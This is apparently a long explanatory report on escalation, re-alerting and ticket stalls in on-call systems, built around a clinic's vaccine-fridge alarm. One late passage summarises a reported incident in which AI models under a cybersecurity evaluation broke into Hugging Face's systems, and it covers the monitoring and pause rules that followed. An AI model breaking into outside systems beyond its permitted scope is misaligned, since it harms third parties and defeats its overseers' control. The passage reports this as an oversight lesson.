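Shifts follow local time, which repeats an hour once a year. On Sunday 25 October 2026, British clocks go back from 02:00 to 01:00. Suppose the clinic is in Britain and the deputy takes over from the manager at 01:30. A simple program checks the local time and picks the manager before 01:30 and the deputy afterwards. The table lists the program's choices by UTC, the worldwide reference time, which doesn't change when the clocks do.

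| UTC | Clock on the clinic's wall | Person the program picks |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 to 00:30 | 01:00 to 01:30, summer time | Manager |
| 00:30 to 01:00 | 01:30 to 02:00, summer time | Deputy |
| 01:00 to 01:30 | 01:00 to 01:30, winter time | Manager |
| From 01:30 | From 01:30, winter time | Deputy |

The manager goes off shift, goes to bed, and half an hour later is on call again for 30 minutes without knowing it. If the fridge fails during that time, the first text goes to the manager, who has no reason to keep their phone on.

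A program that stores each shift's start and end separately can do worse. If it takes the end of the manager's shift as the first 01:30 and the start of the deputy's as the second, nobody is on duty for an hour. If it does the reverse, both are on duty for that hour. The manager and deputy can also make the same mistake themselves.

The remedy is to store the handover as a single moment in UTC, either 00:30 or 01:30, and to end one shift and start the other at that moment. The clinic could also hand over at 09:00 instead. In spring, British clocks jump from 01:00 to 02:00, so 01:30 doesn't occur, and a program that waits for the clock to show exactly 01:30 won't hand over that night.

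Timeouts need UTC as well. If a program adds 15 minutes to a local time of 01:50, just before the clocks go back, Python's ordinary date arithmetic gives 02:05. The clock won't show 02:05 until 75 minutes later, so the director would have an hour longer to answer than intended.

A wrong time zone causes the same kind of fault all year round. PagerDuty's *Shift-Based Schedules* explains that a new schedule takes the account's time zone unless somebody changes it. Datadog has the user choose a zone for each schedule. Suppose the clinic belongs to a company whose account is set to New York time, and someone enters a night shift of 18:00 to 08:00. In London that shift normally runs from 23:00 to 13:00. If day staff cover 08:00 to 18:00 London time, nobody is on call from 18:00 to 23:00 every evening, although the two shifts appear to fit together on screen.

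### A schedule with nobody on it

If a level has nobody on call, Datadog skips it immediately and marks the step as skipped. PagerDuty also moves to the next level that has somebody. Some other on-call software waits out the empty level's whole timeout first, even though nobody there can respond.

If every level is empty, skipping empty levels means the page reaches nobody. Datadog's documentation on escalation policies doesn't cover this case. Taken literally, its rules would let a page run through all its steps and repeats immediately. If the customer has also switched on automatic closing, Datadog could then mark the page "Resolved" even though nobody was notified. The documentation doesn't confirm this, so a customer with gaps in the schedule would have to test it.

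PagerDuty's rule is clearer, but it is worse for the fridge. In *incidents not created*, a thread on the company's user forum, a customer with nobody scheduled from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. asks why no incidents appear overnight. The reply is that PagerDuty creates an incident only if at least one person is on call somewhere in the policy. Another forum page, *Notifications*, gives the example of three levels that are all empty from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m., so an event at 10 p.m. creates no incident and notifies nobody. The monitoring company Honeycomb warns its customers about this behaviour.

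According to *Low urgency incident*, PagerDuty creates no incident for an event that arrives when nobody is on call. PagerDuty can raise an incident from low to high urgency when business hours begin, but in this case there is no incident to raise. If the fridge program sends its event only once, at 02:10, PagerDuty will have nothing to show on Monday, whereas the original alert-once function at least leaves a ticket. A program that sends the event every minute should do better, because the first event after somebody comes on call can create the incident.

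Zenduty's *what happens when no one is on call* describes a third behaviour, in which the software creates the incident but assigns it to nobody. This still wakes no one, but somebody who opens the incident list can find it.

The clinic's program could handle an empty schedule like this:

```
for level in 1, 2, 3:
    who = on_duty(level, now)
    if who exists: message who, set the deadline, and stop here
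message the standing contact
record "nobody on duty"; next_action = now + 15 minutes
```

The *standing contact* is a person or service outside the schedule, such as a security firm staffed 24 hours a day. The 15-minute wait keeps an alert from using up its limited number of repeats immediately when nobody is on shift at any level.

The reply in the PagerDuty thread recommends something similar, an after-hours schedule or a designated person on one of the levels. 2i2c's *escalation policies* describes a version that needs no after-hours staff. 2i2c runs shared computing services and doesn't expect anyone to respond outside working hours, so it fills those hours with a placeholder user whose address is the support mailbox. With the placeholder on call, PagerDuty creates the incident and sends an email that staff read the next working day. This preserves the record without waking anyone, which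 suits an outage that can wait. It would not suit a vaccine fridge that fails over a weekend, because nobody would read the email until Monday.

### What hospitals have measured

Hospital laboratories provide some of the best figures on unanswered alerts. When a test suggests that a patient is in immediate danger, the laboratory has to tell a clinician, and many hospitals record when someone acknowledges the result. These *critical results* arrive at all hours, and hospitals always have staff on site.

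*Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting* (Davids, Zemlin and Kruger, 2024) examined 2,451 critical results from six months in 2021 and 2022 at Tygerberg Academic Hospital in Cape Town. Clinicians acknowledged 1,681 of them (68.6 percent) on the laboratory's computer system within 24 hours. The researchers had expected acknowledgement to take about four hours. Among the results acknowledged within a day, the median time ranged from 80 to 198 minutes depending on the ward.

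The other third may still have been treated. Acknowledgment meant opening the result on the system, and a doctor who had already heard the result by phone might not open it. In a sample of 120 patients' records, 65 clinical decisions relied on tests that staff had done at the bedside.

The hospital's system can also text a clinician automatically, but it did so for only 256 results, mostly because request forms lacked a registration number or the system had no phone number. Staff phoned through the other 2,195. Time to acknowledgment did not differ significantly between texts and calls (p = 0.454). Nobody assigned results to the two methods at random, so the comparison doesn't prove they work equally well, but it gives the clinic little reason to expect faster answers from automating a message. Davids and colleagues also point out that the clinician who requested a test may be off duty when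 the result arrives. In an earlier audit at the same hospital, only 12.7 percent of critical results went directly to the treating clinician, and nurses or clerks took the rest.

The response rate was much lower in an intensive-care pilot in Atlanta, where the hospital sent push notifications to clinicians' phones for 1,414 critical results over three months in 2019. *Push notifications for critical labs results* (Adhyaru, Hilburn and colleagues, 2023) reports that clinicians acknowledged 82 of these electronically, or 5.8 percent. If nobody acknowledged a result within 10 minutes, a laboratory technician phoned, so the other 1,332 were still followed up. Code that sends each alert only once would have left them without any follow-up.

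Adhyaru and colleagues suggest several causes. New doctors rotated in every month, and some didn't know the system. Others already had the patient's record open and dismissed the notification. After handovers, notifications went to the patient's care team but not always to the members on call. A fresh lookup would fix only that last fault, and the researchers don't say how many of the 1,332 it explains.

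By contrast, *Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a median time to acknowledgment of 35 seconds in 53,639 records from 2023 at the Affiliated Hospital of Nantong University in China. Staff acknowledged 94.57 percent within 15 minutes, and 1 percent took more than an hour. But the study included only records with a complete acknowledgment time. It would therefore have excluded any result that nobody acknowledged, so it cannot show how often that happened.

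Delays were most common in the emergency department, where 9.53 percent of results took more than 15 minutes. He and colleagues suspect that workload, too many alarms and shared responsibility cause the delays, but they measured none of these. They propose an escalation rule for the hospital's nurse managers, under which an alert would go to the nurse in charge after 5 minutes, the attending physician after 10 and the head of department after 15. Under that rule, 2,914 results would have reached a head of department in 2023, or about eight a day across the hospital.

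When a laboratory in Palma, Spain, can't reach the doctor about an outpatient's critical test result, it calls the emergency health service, which is always on shift. *Assessment of a laboratory critical risk result notification protocol* (Delgado Rodríguez, Pastor García and colleagues, 2019) reports that adding this fallback considerably reduced failed notifications, especially for outpatients, but gives no figures from before the change. In 2017 the laboratory had 5,601 critical results and recorded 14 failed notifications. One involved an outpatient, and the other 13 were in the hospital's own emergency room, which the fallback doesn't cover. Staff also chose not to report about a quarter of the critical results, partly so that urgent calls wouldn't be missed among the rest.

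In *National survey on current situation of critical value reporting in 973 laboratories* (Fei, Zhao and colleagues, 2017), Chinese laboratories also cited missing contact details as a reason critical results went unreported. Forms without the clinician's contact details, omissions by laboratory staff and failed connections each came up 192 times across inpatients, outpatients and urgent cases. An alerting program that finds an empty phone-number field faces the same problem as a laboratory with one of those incomplete forms.

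None of these studies compares daytime and night-time acknowledgment, and He and colleagues say they did not examine shift differences. *Delay in reviewing test results prolongs hospital length of stay* comes closest, but it covers inpatient laboratory tests in general. Clinicians took an average of 7.5 hours to read the results of tests ordered after 2 p.m., against 5.2 hours for earlier ones. The laboratory took about 10 hours to complete the later tests, so many of those results probably arrived at night and went unread until the morning round. Most weren't urgent, and nobody was trying to wake a doctor about them. The figures support the idea that night-time alerts get slower answers, but the clinic's assumed rates of 40, 50 and 60 percent are still guesses.

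### Waking someone or waiting until morning

An alert can safely wait until morning if the next shift will see it and have time to deal with the problem before it causes harm. Suppose moving the clinic's vaccine takes an hour and staff arrive at 08:00 on weekdays.

| Vaccine and failure time | Wait plus one hour | Time until harm | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna, Tuesday 02:10 | 6 h 50 min | 12 h | Yes |
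| Moderna, Tuesday 18:30 | 14 h 30 min | 12 h | No |
| Moderna, Saturday 02:10 | 54 h 50 min | 12 h | No |
| Flu, Saturday 02:10 | 54 h 50 min | 7 days | Yes |

An alert from the same fridge can therefore justify a phone call on one night and not on another. A rule such as "no texts between 22:00 and 07:00" doesn't allow for this. Neither does labelling every fridge alert "urgent", which would wake the manager for stock that could have waited.

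The table treats the limits as exact, though, and the flu figure comes from one hospital's chief of staff. Holding an alert until morning also rules out an easy fix. If someone has left the fridge door open, a person who lives nearby could close it at 02:30 and save stock that would be in doubt by 08:00. When the clinic doesn't know what is in the fridge or how fast it is warming, waking someone unnecessarily is a smaller mistake than holding an urgent alert.

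The repair itself can take most of the time available to respond to an alarm. If cooling fails at the Stanford facility, the xenon warms by about one degree an hour, and the operators have about 12 hours to remove it before the pressure exceeds the equipment's rating. Angelico and colleagues write that this spares them from responding immediately to power cuts. But they typically recover 10 kg of xenon in three hours. At that rate, the roughly 34 kg in one of their detectors would take about 10 hours, leaving less than two hours for somebody to notice the alarm and start the recovery. Recovery can be up to three times as fast if the operators warm the cooling fluid first, so the margin may be wider in practice. Even so, the alarm timeout should be based on the time left after subtracting the recovery time, rather than the full 12 hours.

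Waiting is sometimes kinder to the people receiving the news. *Newborn screening timeliness quality improvement initiative* reports that some US screening programmes work seven days a week but, by agreement with specialists, hold positive results until office hours for certain disorders where a short delay isn't critical. Parents who heard on a Saturday would have a long wait before they could speak to anyone who could help. The study could not link such decisions to children's health, so it doesn't establish that holding results is harmless.

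An alert that waits still needs a set time when the wait ends. In *Notify / Alert next on rotation when there are gaps in schedule*, a question on Atlassian's user forum, Fossi (2022) asks how to send alerts from an uncovered night to the next person on shift. Fossi suggests scheduling somebody for all 24 hours and having the software delay the notifications until 5 a.m. The alert then has an owner from the start, and only the notification is delayed.

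In the clinic's original function, a programmer might add quiet hours by skipping the text message on line 8 at night. Line 13 would still set the flag, so the manager would get no text at 02:10 or at 07:00. In the repaired version, quiet hours should only change the alert's next-action time to 07:00. The heartbeat should stay the same, and the manager should still have five minutes to answer after the 07:00 text.

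## Why do tickets stall after someone has acknowledged them?

Tickets stall after an acknowledgment because the acknowledgment stops the escalation chain, and often no other timer is running. When the clinic's deputy replies "OK" at 02:17 on Saturday, the program stops sending texts and never contacts the director. If the deputy then falls asleep, goes off shift or forgets, the fridge stays warm, but the record now has the deputy's name on it and looks as if someone is handling the problem.

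PagerDuty describes an acknowledged incident as one that somebody is working on, but someone can acknowledge an incident with a two-letter text without starting work on it. According to Splunk's *Auto-resolve and pop-out-of-ack*, a help page for another on-call product, people can forget or ignore incidents they have acknowledged during a major emergency or in the middle of the night.

The closest figures on how often acknowledged tickets stall come from hospitals. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* cites one study in which follow-up was inappropriate or incomplete for 6.8 percent of abnormal-result alerts, and another in which this was true of 62 percent of abnormal glucose screening results. The studies define follow-up differently, so neither figure can be used as a rate for fridge alerts.

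### One stall and one re-alert

With the repaired program's 60-minute re-alert, the fridge ticket could go like this:

- 02:10: the fridge fails, the program opens a ticket and the manager gets a text.
- 02:15: the manager has not answered, and the deputy gets a text.
- 02:17: the deputy replies "OK", lies back for a moment and falls asleep.
- 03:17: the fridge is still warm, so the program starts the chain again and texts the manager.
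- 03:22: the manager has not answered, and the deputy gets a second text and wakes up.
- 03:24: the deputy replies "OK" again and drives to the clinic.
- 04:10: the deputy has moved the vaccine to a working fridge, with ten hours of the Moderna limit left.

Without the re-alert, nobody would get another message after 02:17. A ticket sweep on Monday morning might not help either, because the repaired program's sweep skips any ticket whose alert is still open, on the assumption that the alert has its own timer.

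### Resuming the chain or starting it again

On-call products differ in whom they notify first after a stall. According to PagerDuty's *Configurable Service Settings*, when the acknowledgement timeout (the re-alert timer) runs out, the software notifies the people already assigned to the incident and, if the shift has changed, the person now on call. Escalation then resumes.

*Repeating acknowledged escalations*, from incident.io's documentation, describes how the software restarts an escalation that someone has acknowledged if the alert is still active. The escalation first moves to a status called "Pending repeat" and the messages stop. After a set interval, the software starts again at the first level and looks up who is on call. If the alert resolves before then, the software cancels the repeat.

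Suppose the deputy acknowledges at 02:17 and then does nothing, and both products use a 30-minute interval. If PagerDuty resumes from the deputy's level, the next messages go out as follows.

| Time | PagerDuty | incident.io |
|---|---|---|
| 02:47 | Deputy | Manager |
| 02:52 | | Deputy |
| 02:57 | Director | |
| 03:02 | | Director |

PagerDuty's rule alerts the director five minutes sooner, while incident.io's gives the manager another chance to wake up. The difference matters little for a fridge. Both rules still work after a shift change, because neither relies only on the person who acknowledged the alert and has since gone home.

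The incident.io interval can be from 5 minutes to 4 days, and the repeats stop 7 days after the original escalation began, even if the alert is still active. With the longest interval, the deputy's "OK" on Saturday would silence the alert until Wednesday, and the alert would repeat only once before the 7-day limit.

PagerDuty's re-alert timeout is off by default, and it isn't easy to find. cloaked1 (2025), in *How to re-alert on acknowedged alert after incident remains unresolved*, asked on the company's forum how to turn it on after looking for it among the escalation policies. It is in the settings for each service. Unlike PagerDuty's website, Pulumi, a tool for configuring online services with code, sets the timeout to 30 minutes if the code doesn't mention it, according to Pulumi's documentation. AI-generated Pulumi code that omits the timeout could therefore still produce a re-alert.

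PagerDuty also doesn't escalate low-urgency incidents to the next level when nobody acknowledges them. If the clinic labelled its fridge alerts "low urgency", a re-alert would probably go back to the deputy and not to anyone above them.

### How long to wait before asking again

The interval has to be short enough to survive a few empty acknowledgments, where someone replies "OK" and does nothing. Suppose each pass through the chain takes up to half an hour to produce an answer, and moving the vaccine takes an hour. With an interval of *T* hours and *k* empty acknowledgments in a row, the vaccine is safe if

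*k*(*T* + 0.5) + 0.5 + 1 ≤ 12

The clinic can tolerate seven acknowledgments without follow-up if the interval is one hour, two if it is four hours, and none if it is 12 hours.

If the timeout is too short, people get alerted again while they are still working on the problem. In *Acknowledge button on iOS seems to only snooze*, a thread on PagerDuty's forum, a user complains of being woken 10 minutes after acknowledging an incident. Someone replies that the acknowledgement timeout is probably responsible and suggests lengthening it or turning it off. Turning it off would let the user sleep, but acknowledged incidents could then stall unnoticed again.

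Spike's *Acknowledge timeout*, the documentation for another alerting product, suggests 20 minutes for critical systems, 60 for severe but non-critical ones, and no timeout for the rest. For the fridge, 20 minutes would be too short because the job takes about an hour. The deputy would get another text while still driving, and the manager would get one without being needed.

A fixed interval is still a rough guess at how long the work will take. PagerDuty lets a responder "snooze" a single incident for a different length of time. In incident.io, a team can set the timer to restart whenever someone posts an update or changes the incident's summary. This avoids interrupting people who are working on the problem, but someone can also keep restarting the timer by writing "looking into it" every 50 minutes without checking the fridge.

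### A ticket in the name of someone who has left

A re-alert depends on somebody having acknowledged the alert. Suppose the manager wakes at 02:12 and reassigns the alert to a technician who left the clinic in the summer but still has an account. According to PagerDuty's *Reassign Incidents*, when an incident is reassigned to an individual, PagerDuty notifies only that person and stops using the escalation policy. If the technician doesn't acknowledge the alert, the acknowledgement timeout never starts and nobody else gets a message.

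PagerDuty recommends reassigning an incident to an escalation level or to another policy, because escalation then continues. For ordinary tickets, the clinic could assign work to a role such as "facilities on call" and look up who holds that role when it sends a reminder. It could also list a departing employee's open tickets before closing the account.

### A clock that stops while the ticket waits

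Many ticket systems have a *service clock*, which compares the time spent on a ticket with a target. The target often comes from a service-level agreement (SLA), a promise about how quickly staff will respond or finish. Staff can usually pause the clock by giving the ticket a status such as "pending" or "on hold".

In Atlassian's *Example*, a support team has 40 hours to complete each request, counted around the clock, but time with the status "Waiting for customer" doesn't count. Suppose the clinic adopts the same rule. At 04:10, after moving the vaccine, the deputy emails the manufacturer to ask whether it is still usable and sets the ticket to a waiting status. Two hours have passed, so 38 remain. If the manufacturer never replies, the ticket will still have 38 hours left for as long as it keeps that status. On Monday, a nurse may find the vaccine in a cold fridge and have no reason to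 doubt that it is usable.

The pause is meant to be fair to staff, who can't make a customer reply. It's reasonable to stop the clock that measures the team's performance during a wait, but the pause also stops the reminder, which needs to keep running. The deputy could set the ticket to come back at 07:30 on Monday whether or not the customer has replied, while the performance clock stays paused.

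The rules for pausing also vary within a single product. According to Zendesk's *Can I pause the SLA timer or reset it under certain conditions*, the clock for a requester's waiting time pauses when a ticket is "pending", while the clock for an agent's working time pauses when a ticket is either "pending" or "on-hold". A third clock, for periodic updates, restarts after each public comment from an agent. An agent could therefore meet a two-day target indefinitely by commenting every day that there is no news. That is acceptable for a clock meant to keep customers informed, but meeting the target doesn't mean the ticket is progressing.

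Mistakes in the settings can stop a clock permanently. ServiceNow's *SLA conditions* gives the example of a clock that runs while a ticket is "New" or "Active" and should pause when it is "On Hold". ServiceNow's default setting cancels the clock instead, because the ticket no longer meets the condition for starting it. In *SLA configuration issue*, a post on ServiceNow's forum, Fathima1 reports that a clock stayed paused after a caller replied and the ticket went back to "In Progress". Testing only whether the clock pauses would miss this fault, so teams should also test that it starts again.

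### Transfers that reset the timer

A ticket can also stall while several people are handling it. In *Need to modify SLA Escalation behaviour* (2013), a Symantec forum user describes a system that should notify management two hours after a ticket opens. Each reassignment resets the timer, so if someone reassigns the ticket after one hour, the notification goes out at three hours. A ticket reassigned every 90 minutes would never trigger the notification.

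PagerDuty's escalation chain also restarts when someone hands an incident to another team's policy, according to a reply to soupafly81 in *Reassigning incidents via escalation policy*. This is sensible, since the new team has only just heard of the problem and needs time to answer, but the chain lacks a second timer that transfers don't reset.

Zendesk has a clock that measures how long each group has had a ticket and ends when the ticket moves on. Its ordinary service clocks run separately. One customer complained that tickets reached a second team already marked as overdue, and Zendesk's staff explained that the mark came from the ordinary clock. The mark reflects how long the person who opened the ticket has been waiting, though it may feel unfair to the second team.

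Sending a ticket to the wrong team is a bigger risk in a large organisation than in a clinic with three contacts. *DeepTriage* (2020), a paper on software for routing incidents in cloud services, notes that there can be hundreds or thousands of teams to choose from, so an incident may go through several before reaching the right one. *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (2024) cites earlier research that choosing the wrong team can make a fix take up to 10 times as long.

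Automatic detection seems to help tickets reach the right team. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), 90.7 percent of the incidents that monitoring systems detected went to the right team first time, while 14.3 percent of the incidents in generative AI services that people detected were reassigned at least once. One likely reason is that the monitoring software puts the name of the faulty service in the ticket's title. The clinic's program could similarly name the fridge and its contents.

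### Closed while the fridge is still warm

Closing a ticket stops the reminders even if nobody has fixed the problem. In *pd integartion*, a message to a Prometheus user group, Delic (2020) describes the risk that someone marks a PagerDuty alert as resolved while the fault is still active. The alert might then take a few hours to trigger again.

Automatic resolution can cause the same problem, and PagerDuty counts the time an incident spends acknowledged towards the limit. Suppose the clinic sets automatic resolution to four hours and the acknowledgement timeout to six. The deputy's "OK" at 02:17 would lead to a re-alert at 08:17, but PagerDuty would close the incident at 06:10 and send nothing more. If both settings are used, the acknowledgement timeout has to be the shorter one. In Splunk's product, both timers are global, so alerts about a fridge and a nearly full disk would have to use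 the same settings.

The repaired program opens a new alert at the next reading above 8°C, which protects against a false closure. But after 04:10 the broken fridge is warm and empty, so the program would start texting people again at 04:24, and closing the alert would silence it for no more than a minute.

The deputy needs a way to record "vaccine moved, fridge empty" and pause the alerts for that fridge. The pause should expire, perhaps at noon on Monday, because somebody may repair and restock the fridge but forget to turn its alarm back on.

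### Escalation in business-process tools

The clinic could also build its ticket process in a general business tool, like those companies use to approve invoices or handle complaints. Vu, Leopold and van der Aa (2025), in *What is Business Process Automation Anyway?*, examined the websites of 18 leading vendors of such tools. Around 80 percent offered support for approvals, in which a manager accepts or rejects a request. Only around 30 percent offered a way to model escalation when someone doesn't do a task in time. So at least about half of the vendors advertised approvals but not escalation, though some may offer escalation without advertising it.

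If a customer's case is still open four hours after its creation, the example rule in Salesforce's *Create an Escalation Rule* moves it to a second support team's queue and notifies a manager and the case's owner. The rule applies while the case is open, even if someone has acknowledged it, so the deputy's "OK" wouldn't stop the escalation.

However, the example counts only business hours. If the clinic's hours were 08:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, a ticket from 02:10 on Saturday would not escalate until noon on Monday. By then the Moderna vaccine would have been past its limit for almost two days.

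An escalation rule can also fail because of when its clock starts. Salesforce Ben's *Tutorial how to create Salesforce escalation rules* lists three options: the clock can run from the case's creation, run from its creation but switch off after the first modification, or run from the latest modification. Only the first measures how long the fridge has had a problem. With the second, correcting a spelling mistake in the fridge ticket could switch off its escalation, and with the third, the same correction would reset the clock.

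### When staff respond and decide to carry on

Some alerts get a prompt answer that turns out to be wrong. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an alert from two weeks earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity in OpenAI's research environment, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required", and the run continued.

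An acknowledgment timeout would not have changed this, because people had answered the alert and assessed it. A re-alert might have prompted them to reassess it before 5 July, when a second alert led responders to take an affected service offline. But the same people, with the same information, could easily have reached the same conclusion. OpenAI writes that even in early July, the significance of some of this activity was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. It also concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

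OpenAI has since changed what staff should do when they are unsure. It now aims for its monitoring system to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas the new rule would require them to rule out a real problem first.

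OpenAI expects people to pause the work when issues are unresolved. It is still working on infrastructure to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time, but this wouldn't override a responder who answers and decides to carry on. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article about the report, goes further than OpenAI's own wording when it says that unresolved issues "will automatically pause the work".

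OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is the company's own assessment after the event, and the people paged would still have had to decide what to do. The company therefore plans to define which behaviours require escalation and who has the authority to stop an evaluation.

Software can shut down an evaluation by itself, but the clinic's program can't move vaccine to another fridge. The clinic can still change the default for the person who answers the alert. Suppose the deputy sees 9°C on the display and decides to wait until Monday. A timer wouldn't prevent that decision, but the CDC's rule against leaving vaccine in a nonfunctioning unit would, because the deputy would have to move the stock first and could look into the fault afterwards.

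## How can the missing behaviour be specified and tested?

The clinic can specify the missing behaviour by answering six questions, none of which requires any knowledge of programming:

- Who is next if the first person doesn't answer?
- How long does each person have?
- What counts as an answer?
- What happens after the last person?
- What happens if nobody is on shift?
- When does an acknowledged alert come back?

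The answers should describe what the program does, because a program can't make anyone pick up a phone. "Make sure somebody responds quickly" is a goal, and two people reading the same message log could disagree about whether the program met it. "If the manager has not replied within 5 minutes, text the deputy" leaves much less room for argument, because they can check the log for a text to the deputy at 02:15. The goal is still worth including because it gives a coding assistant guidance where the answers leave a gap.

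### The fridge request, rewritten

With the timings and fallbacks from the earlier examples, the full request could read:

> Text whoever is on call for facilities when the vaccine fridge goes above 8°C, and open a ticket. The vaccine can spoil after 12 hours and takes an hour to move, so somebody has to take charge in time, at any hour of any day.
>
> 1. Start with the manager on duty, then try the deputy, then the director. Look up names and numbers in the rota before each message.
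> 2. Give the manager 5 minutes to answer, the deputy 10 and the director 15. If a text fails, phone the same person through our second phone company. If the call fails too, try the next person a minute later.
> 3. Only a reply of "OK" from one of these people counts as an answer, not a delivery or read receipt. Accept late answers.
> 4. If the director doesn't answer, start again with the manager. After 90 minutes, slow down to one round an hour. Never close the alert because nobody has answered.
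> 5. If the rota names nobody, phone the security firm and record that nobody was on duty. Repeat every 15 minutes until the firm confirms or somebody comes on duty.
> 6. After an "OK", stop for 60 minutes. If the fridge is still warm then, start again with the manager. A reply of "MOVED" means the vaccine is safe, so close the alert and pause this fridge's alarm until noon on the next working day.
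>
> Treat the fridge as cold again once it has been below 7°C for 15 minutes. Keep the ticket open until a person has recorded whether the vaccine is usable, and send a reminder at 07:30 every working day if nobody has updated it. A restart must not lose an alert or a deadline. Send a signal to our outside monitoring service every minute while the program is working properly. While the fridge is warm and nobody has paused its alarm, the next message must always be scheduled.

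This is more than 20 times as long as the original fifteen words. A clinic that will write only one more sentence could add, "If nobody replies within 5 minutes, try the next person on the staff list, and keep going until somebody does." That roughly answers the first four questions, but it doesn't cover an empty rota or a deputy who replies and then falls asleep.

### Evidence that spelling it out helps

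Nobody seems to have tested whether a request like this produces better alerting code. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) reports a similar comparison on two Python tasks that didn't involve alerting: suggesting free meeting times from a day's calendar, and checking whether a set of requests could fit within limited resources.

All 72 participants had taken courses in writing software requirements. Each did one task with the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o. Everyone with the same task got the same short description, which left out several rules. A third started prompting straight away. Another third first filled in a light template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest first filled in a full template, which also asked for *invariants* (things that must always be true),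 things the program must never do, edge cases, and rules for choosing between equally valid results. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

| Average result | No template | Light template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests failed, out of 33 | 21.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
| Share of invariant tests failed | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Share of tests for unsupported assumptions failed | 58% | 50% | 24% |
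| Predicted minus actual pass rate, in percentage points | +23 | +6 | −22 |

The light template cut failures by 8.7 percent and the full one by 47.2 percent. Even with the full template, the average program failed about a third of the tests, and only one of the 72 passed them all. The raw group differences were highly significant. In a model that adjusted for other factors, the full template still roughly halved the expected failures, but the effect was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205).

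The full template probably did better largely because it asked about the same kinds of rule that the hidden tests checked. The study is therefore better evidence for asking the right questions than for writing longer requests. Someone using the light template could write "Given a fridge above 8°C, when the program checks it, then the manager gets a text" without considering what should happen if the manager doesn't reply. A box for things the program must never do might prompt them to write "stop sending messages while the fridge is warm and nobody has answered".

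Participants without a template overestimated their programs' pass rate by about 23 points, while participants using the full template underestimated it by 22. Onagh and Nayebi call this better calibration, but the error was almost as large, and the light template group's estimates were the most accurate at first. For a vaccine alarm, underestimating is the safer mistake, because someone who doubts the program is more likely to test it.

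Participants with the full template mentioned only 60 percent of their specified elements when prompting the model, so the clinic should paste the whole request into its prompt. GPT-4o is now an old model. A newer assistant may infer more of what a short request leaves out, and the full request would then make less difference.

There is a parallel case in security, with newer models. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) gave coding models a list of security requirements selected for each task. On 59 Python tasks, the share of Claude Opus 4.7's programs that passed every security test rose from 44.1 to 78.0 percent. On 28 web applications written by Claude Opus 4.5, the share of working programs that withstood every attack rose from 65 percent (17 of 26) to 86 percent (18 of 21). The second comparison is weaker because the samples are small and the two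 sets of working programs differ.

Many of the requirements in the Python experiment were general. For a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers, one item was just "general validation of external input", and another referred to controlled failure. The model chose the specific limit, rejecting inputs above 100,000. A clinic, or the company that supplies its coding assistant, could similarly attach a general rule to every request, such as "an urgent alert needs a deadline and a next person". Whether a model would turn that rule into a working escalation chain is untested.

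The list helped only with what was on it. In one web application, none of the list's 41 requirements covered a type of slow text search that an attacker can exploit, and the program failed the test for this flaw with or without the list.

The number of programs that were both secure and fully functional did not rise significantly in either experiment. It went from 12 to 18 of the 59 Python tasks and from 17 to 18 of the 28 web applications. Farinha attributes this mostly to stricter code failing tests that relied on values the task never stated. For example, one program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1". Farinha created the requirements collection and judged the causes of the failures alone, and each model had one attempt per task.

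### The core rule as a formula

At the centre of the rewritten request is one rule: within T minutes of each notification, somebody acknowledges the alert or the program sends it to the next level. Engineers can write such a rule in *temporal logic*, a notation for what must happen over time. In Metric Temporal Logic, which can express time limits, it looks like this:

```
□ ( notify(n) → ◇[0, T(n)] ( acknowledge ∨ resolve ∨ notify(n+1) ) )
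```

The square means "at every moment", the arrow means "if this happens, then", the diamond means "within the next T(n) minutes", and ∨ means "or". T(1), T(2) and T(3) are the 5, 10 and 15 minutes in the request. After the director, n+1 goes back to 1. The formula includes "resolve" because the fridge may cool down before anyone answers.

This is a *bounded response* requirement, in which one event must follow another within a time limit. The University of Kaiserslautern's *Bounded Response* gives the example of a machine that must inform the user within 11 time units of suspecting a malfunction. The clinic's original function arguably meets a similar requirement, because it texts the manager within a minute. The formula above also limits how long that text can go unanswered.

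A short test can show that a program breaks the rule. If the clock reaches 02:16 and the log has no reply, no recovery and no text to the deputy, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Computer scientists call a rule like this a *safety property*. "Somebody eventually answers" is a *liveness property*, which no finite test can refute because somebody might still answer after the test ends. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) distinguishes the two by whether a finite observation can refute them.

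The time limit makes the rule testable. Henzinger (1992) points out in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a response that must come "eventually" is a liveness property, but one with a deadline has many characteristics of a safety property, provided that time keeps moving. For the clinic, a test can therefore check whether the program contacts the deputy on time, while live monitoring has to check whether the deputy wakes up.

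The formula also has two loopholes. A program that never sends a message satisfies it, because there is no notification to follow up. So does a program that texts all three people every five minutes. Three companion rules close these loopholes and cover the time after an acknowledgment:

- The manager gets the first text within two minutes of the fridge passing 8°C.
- The next person gets nothing until the previous person's time is up, unless a message has failed.
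- Within 60 minutes of an acknowledgment, the alert is resolved or the manager gets a new text.

Under these rules, an alert can stall only if the rota is empty, a case that needs its own rule. Otherwise, every notification leads to another notification, an acknowledgment or a resolution, and every acknowledgment leads to a resolution or a new notification.

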